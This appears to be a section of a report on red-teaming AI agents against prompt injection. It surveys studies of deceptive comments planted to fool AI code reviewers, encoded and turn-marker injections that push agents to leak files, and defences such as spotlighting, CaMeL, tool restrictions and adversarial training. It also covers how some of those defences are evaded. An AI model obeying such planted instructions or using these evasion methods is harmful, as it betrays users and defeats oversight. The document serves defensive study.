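Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) started with a real attempt to mislead an AI reviewer, then tested it in controlled conditions. Cloudflare runs short programs for its customers and uses language models to check the programs for abuse. In March 2026, it found a program containing thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, that told any AI reading them that the code was safe.

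Its researchers took 100 programs known to be malicious or abusive, added similar comments, and asked seven models to classify them, making 18,400 calls in total. On the most vulnerable model, adding 20 comments cut the detection rate from 90% to 67%. Adding 1,000 often had the opposite effect, because several models treated so many assurances as a warning sign. Program size mattered much more. The models caught nearly all malicious programs under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, whether or not they contained misleading comments.

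Cloudflare also reports that comments worked best when they made up less than 1% of a file. Detection averaged 53% for those files, compared with 67% for programs without added comments and 99% for files that were more than a quarter comments. This comparison is misleading because file size may explain much of the apparent advantage of subtle comments. A given number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file, so files in the "under 1%" group were probably larger on average, and the models struggled with large files anyway. In one group of similarly sized files, adding comments raised detection by 4.9 percentage points.

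The original program combined false assurances with several languages and heavy repetition. In the test, a large amount of harmless code hid malicious programs better than any of the added comments did, and no encoding was necessary. A red team that tests an agent only on short documents could miss this weakness, even if it tried every technique in PIAtlas.

Cloudflare's study is limited as evidence about agents because the models only had to label a program, so a successful attack produced a wrong verdict rather than a harmful action. The researchers also inserted the comments automatically and had to shorten 47 of the programs to fit the models' limits. Cloudflare warns that processing by a model's host could change the results.

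### Do laboratory rates exaggerate the danger?

There is a good case that laboratory tests overstate the risk. Laboratory attackers often know the task, try hundreds of times and face no filters, while most planted instructions on the public web are crude. If an agent read pages at random from the archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, and followed 0.6% of the injections it found, it would follow an injection on about one in every 20 million pages. The most likely result of following one would be a useless summary.

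This estimate is rough because agents don't visit pages at random and the 100 injections in the test were not weighted by how common they are. It also assumes that the attacker waits for an agent to visit a page, but someone who emails a particular company's assistant doesn't depend on a chance visit.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that even low success rates matter because an agent may process thousands of outside documents a day. The argument is sound, but the success rate applies only to documents that contain an attack. An agent that reads 5,000 harmless emails a day is in no danger from them. If it also reads ten hostile emails a day, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of success (the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena), attackers will succeed about 18 times a year. The number of hostile messages is therefore as important as the success rate, and few companies are likely to know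 how many they receive.

Public evidence probably also undercounts real attacks. Web archives leave out private email and most social media, and searches for stock phrases miss encoded text. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a website could show an injection only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive. Victims may not notice a successful attack, because the agent can finish the user's task normally and never mention what else it did. The lack of confirmed thefts is reassuring, but much less than it would be if thefts were easy to notice.

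Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different attackers. Laboratory rates probably exaggerate the danger from instructions left on a web page for any AI that reads it, but they are less likely to exaggerate the danger from someone who has chosen a target, can reach it directly and has time to prepare. EchoLeak is the more relevant precedent for that second attacker, since one suitable email could have been enough for the attack to succeed.

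An agent's access is usually a better guide than the attack's success rate to which findings a client should deal with first. A 1% success rate against an agent that reads strangers' emails, holds confidential files and can send messages without approval is much more serious than a 50% rate against an agent that can only summarise public web pages. Whether the attacker used an encoding makes little difference to this comparison.

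## Repairing the system and testing it again

Once a client has chosen a finding to fix, the developers need to know what to change. The red team can help by replaying the attack with one part removed at a time to see which removals stop it from working.

### Finding what to repair

Suppose a stranger's email contains an encoded instruction, and the agent decodes it and forwards a confidential file. Three replays would each test a different repair:

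| Change to the replay | Problem, if the attack stops | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the instruction in plain text | The filter could not read the encoded version | Decode or clean text before the filter inspects it | Damage to harmless text that looks encoded |
| Delete the instruction and keep the rest of the email | The agent took an instruction from data | Mark outside text as data, or train the model to ignore instructions in it | An agent that may abandon legitimate tasks |
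| Stop the agent from sending files to outside addresses | The agent had more access than it needed | Limit what outside text can make the agent do | Tasks the agent can no longer complete |

Any one of the three changes would probably stop this attack, because the attack needs all of its parts. The replays therefore show which repairs would work, but not which is best. A filter that decodes text may still miss the same request in ordinary prose. An agent that can't send files to outside addresses won't email this file to a stranger, however the request is worded, but that restriction is more likely to interfere with the agent's work.

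If the plain version works as well as the encoded one, the encoding added nothing and a decoder would not have stopped the attack. The team should run each replay many times before drawing a conclusion, because an attack that works half the time has about a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row.

The top teams in the first phase of LLMail-Inject often imitated the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. For the second phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues stripped such markers from the input. This should do little harm, because ordinary emails hardly ever contain them. Deleting every invisible character or blocking all Base64 is much riskier, because some writing systems need invisible characters and some attachments need Base64.

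### Spotlighting

Defenders can use encodings too. In 2024, Hines, Lopez and colleagues, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed changing how outside text looks so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Spotlighting has three forms:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, for example by replacing every space with a caret.
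- Encoding converts the whole document to Base64 or a similar form.

In each case, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the document.

"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" tested three defences on GPT models from 2023, using 1,000 documents that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, the attack worked more than half the time. Delimiting roughly halved the success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero.

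Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks, but encoding reduced them a lot because the model made mistakes when decoding. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models. They advised against delimiting because an attacker who learned the markers could copy them.

These results now look much too optimistic. The keyword attack was simple, and nobody revised it to get past the defence. The search program that Nasr and colleagues used almost always got past spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, they describe the version they tested as delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind reports that a version of datamarking with markers throughout the text also barely helped Gemini 2.0,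 even against attacks written for an undefended model.

Neither test covers the encoding form, which may resist attacks better on current models. A developer who tries it should run the filter before encoding the document, or the filter will scan only Base64. Spotlighting has low enough overhead to add as an extra layer, but adding it isn't a good reason to mark a finding as fixed.

### Limiting what outside text can do

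Spotlighting relies on the model to ignore an injection. A developer can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey one, and design the agent so that obeying does little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to do this:

| Pattern | How it works | What remains open, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
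| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Developers must foresee every useful request |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | An injection can change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can cause a wrong answer about itself |
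| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | An injection can corrupt what the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The agent writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | An injection can still alter the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Retrieved text can still contain an injection |

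For example, suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, before the agent opens the calendar, it commits to reading it and emailing the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can put nonsense in the email, but it can't add a second email to a stranger. Encoding the injection wouldn't change this, because the limit doesn't depend on recognising the injection.

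A fixed plan can still contain dangerous tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent allowed only to find and move files could be tricked into moving private files to a public drive. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and other researchers proposed in 2025, combines two models with checks on where data came from. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

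1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a program to carry it out.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads outside text and returns values that the program needs, such as an email address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against a policy. For example, the policy might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

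*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan. The injection can only make an answer wrong, but the program will then use that answer.

A defence can greatly reduce how much ordinary work an agent completes. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases, compared with 47.0% without a defence. But with no attack under way, the agent completed only 38.0% of users' tasks, down from 82.7%. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions in these tests, so the drop might be smaller in a product that asks the user for approval.

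Other tests differ on how much CaMeL lowers task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents. He and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-4B completed 57.7% of tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it. Such a small model is unlikely to be better than GPT-4.1 at working within CaMeL, so the two teams probably set it up differently. The policy checks may explain much of the gap, since Garby and colleagues report that turning them on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes.

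CaMeL also doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. For example, if a user asks an agent to work through a colleague's to-do list, the agent is supposed to choose its actions based on outside text. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on open-ended tasks for this reason.

Some attacks remain possible even when a task suits CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that outside text can influence which branch of a plan runs. Suppose a plan does one thing if the quarantined model answers yes and another if it answers no. An injection could make the answer depend on a private note, and anyone who can see what the agent does next would learn something about the note. Fake content is also a problem for agents that operate a computer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a defence added to a CaMeL-style agent struggled to tell fake cookie banners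 from real ones without disrupting ordinary work.

Garby and colleagues found another leak in how CaMeL labels data. CaMeL updates the label on a value only when the program changes that value, so a value that stays the same because of a secret can reveal the secret. Their own agent, which relies on computer-checked security proofs, avoids this leak. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

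### Cheaper restrictions

A developer can restrict tools without adopting a design like CaMeL, but simple restrictions can also stop the agent from completing many of its tasks. In *The Same Zero* (2026), making a banking agent choose its tools before it read any outside text reduced the attack success rate from 4.3% to zero, but task completion fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. Few clients would accept such a large drop in task completion to prevent attacks that rarely succeeded.

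A list of approved payees is narrower. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that such a list cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The test had so few tasks that a single failure caused the whole drop, so the result is a poor estimate of the share of ordinary tasks the list would block in a real bank. It does show that the repair would affect users who pay someone new.

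The choice of policy can greatly affect how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo, using the same software for both. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under one and 33.2% under the other.

Hempel and colleagues' own system, Kairos, is designed to avoid the loss by delaying doubtful actions instead of refusing them. The agent continues working on a temporary copy of its files, and another language model later decides whether the action fits the user's task. Like a check on a whole plan, this later decision can use evidence that wasn't available when the agent proposed the action. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 2.7% of cases and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When the software refused every doubtful action, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

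In a test with a different agent model, adaptive attacks against Kairos succeeded in 8.8% of cases. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so other researchers should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the exact figures.

### Training the model on attacks

If an agent has to act freely on what it reads, developers can train its model to resist injections. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks generated by its own automated red team. It then tested the model in two scenarios, with three automated attackers trying to make it leak a passport number through an email or a calendar entry. The attacks succeeded about 42% of the time on average, compared with 89% on Gemini 2.0. Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, so the training on attacks may not explain the whole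 difference.

One attacker still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. Google DeepMind cut this to 6.2% by following the outside text with a warning not to reveal private information. Most of that improvement probably came from the warning, since it had held the same attacker to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. But the warning could also stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to.

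### Why more successful attacks can make worse training data

One might expect the best attack tool to supply the best training data. He and colleagues tested this in *PIPETTE*, released in November 2026. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained the model on the attacks that each tool had found, and tried three new attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. They later did the same with a tool of their own:

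| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Working injections collected | Test tasks hijacked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| PIPETTE's tool | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

(The last column gives the result for whichever of the three new attacks did best.)

PISmith broke about twice as many practice tasks as RL-Hammer, but the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack. The sample is small, and the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 21 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. He and colleagues also tried a second model and a second training method. Training on PISmith's data produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but apart from the one in the table, the differences were only one or two tasks. This is good evidence that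 a higher attack success rate doesn't guarantee better training data, but it only weakly suggests that a higher rate makes the data worse.

The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose tasks where simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The hijacking rates are therefore not estimates for AgentDojo as a whole.

### Repeated strategies

He and colleagues suspect that the attack tools kept reusing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both tools try to encourage variety, but their measures depend on wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, according to its creators. A model trained on thousands of such variations might learn to resist only a few strategies. Zorz (2026) argues in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when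 a vendor boasts of testing against thousands of successful attacks, it is fair for buyers to ask how many were really the same attack.

To check their explanation, He and colleagues used language models to list the strategies in each tool's attacks and score how well those strategies explained a set of new attacks. The scores for RL-Hammer and PISmith soon stopped rising. This supports their explanation, but nobody has checked the scores against human judgements. The tools also differed in other ways, such as how many attacks they collected, and He and colleagues don't claim that repetition was the only cause.

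PIPETTE's attack tool earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a strategy that its existing list of strategies doesn't explain. This encourages new strategies, but probably not new combinations of old ones. If the list already explains both halves of a combined attack, the tool gains little extra reward for combining them. A team worried about combinations would need to add a separate reward for them.

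The second half of PIPETTE changes how the agent learns. Before acting, the agent must check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's task. Training also compares what the agent writes with what it would have written if told to ignore or follow the injection. This is meant to teach the agent to continue the user's task instead of giving up whenever a document looks suspicious.

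He and colleagues tested the complete method on three models with two adaptive attackers, which had about 250 tries per task. The stronger attacker's success rate fell from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b. In a separate test without attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of tasks before PIPETTE and 65.0% after.

These improvements are large, but they come from the same 40 tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) provides some support using a different method. It also trained small models on varied attacks, and its hardest adaptive attack succeeded 7.5% of the time on one model and 5% on another. But a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote PIPETTE's adaptive attacks, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often. He and colleagues also ran only one round of attack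 and retraining, which they acknowledge can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained agent.

### Retesting the repaired system

The retest should start with the original attack, run many times on both the old and the repaired system. If the attack now fails on both, something other than the repair may have changed, such as a hosted model. The number of runs needed depends on how often the attack used to work. If it succeeded 5% of the time, 20 runs would produce no successes about 36% of the time even if the repair did nothing. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

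The team should then test each part of the attack alone. Suppose the developers changed a filter to stop a Base64 injection. The testers can send the same instruction in plain text, then send harmless text in Base64. If the plain instruction gets through, the weakness wasn't limited to encoded input. If the filter blocks the harmless text, it may be reacting to the encoding rather than the instruction.

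Testers who haven't seen the repair then write new attacks. They are more likely to try something its designers overlooked, because people who know what a repair does can easily end up testing the cases it was built to handle. Afterwards, a second group can attack with full knowledge of the repair, which is a stricter test.

Google DeepMind's results show why replaying old attacks isn't enough. A set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded up to 94.6% of the time. The old and new tests used different scenarios, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the replay alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look much more secure than it was.

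The retest should still include the old attacks, because the adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026) sometimes did worse than a fixed attack. The team should count a scenario as broken if either an old or a new attack succeeds.

The testers also need to confirm that the agent received each attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a small banking test in which the agent made the attacker's payment in four of six runs. In the other two, the agent never read the injection, so the attack succeeded every time the agent read it. One of the test's automatic checks also had a bug that made a condition always true. Reading a few full records by hand would probably have revealed both problems.

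Finally, the team should give the old and repaired systems the same ordinary tasks and compare how many each completes. The tasks should include harmless ones that resemble the attack, such as opening a Base64 attachment or paying someone for the first time. Small losses are hard to detect. With 100 tasks, a fall in the completion rate from 90% to 85% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

The tasks also need to resemble the agent's real work. In *AgentDyn* (2026), an agent protected by special training completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, but only 53.4% of a more open-ended set. Testing only on AgentDojo would have greatly understated how much the repair reduced the agent's ability to complete tasks.

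### Sharing the attacks

After the repair, the red team has to decide who should see the attack. Dziemian and colleagues, who organised the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, shared most of their attacks privately. They gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full data to the British and American government AI institutes. They published the software for running the scenarios and the 95 Qwen attacks that had failed on every closed model. Other researchers can ask for an evaluation on the 2,679 attacks in the full benchmark.

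Abdelnabi and colleagues released all 208,095 distinct prompts from the LLMail-Inject contest, together with the code and details of the defences. They argue that most public benchmarks contain too few kinds of attack, so developers can build defences that do well on the benchmarks and fail elsewhere. For example, attacks from earlier benchmarks succeeded less than 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but attacks from the contest succeeded 32% of the time.

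The same data is public, so attackers could also reuse the prompts or generate new ones from them. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that prompts from the contest succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini, a model released after the contest. They also had a language model write 500 new attacks based on techniques from successful entries. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

Publishing attacks also makes them less useful as a test. Keeping them private avoids this, but outsiders then can't check the results. Running private attacks on request, as the Arena's organisers offer to do, is a reasonable compromise, though it requires trust in whoever runs the test.

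The case for publishing attacks in full is strongest when they target a simulated product and developers have had time to respond. It is much weaker for attacks that beat the most resistant models, because in the Arena such attacks also worked on many other models. A company that finds an attack on a live product should first send the working text privately to whoever can fix the problem. It can later publish the delivery method, the class of technique and the success counts before and after the repair, which would help other defenders without giving attackers text to copy.
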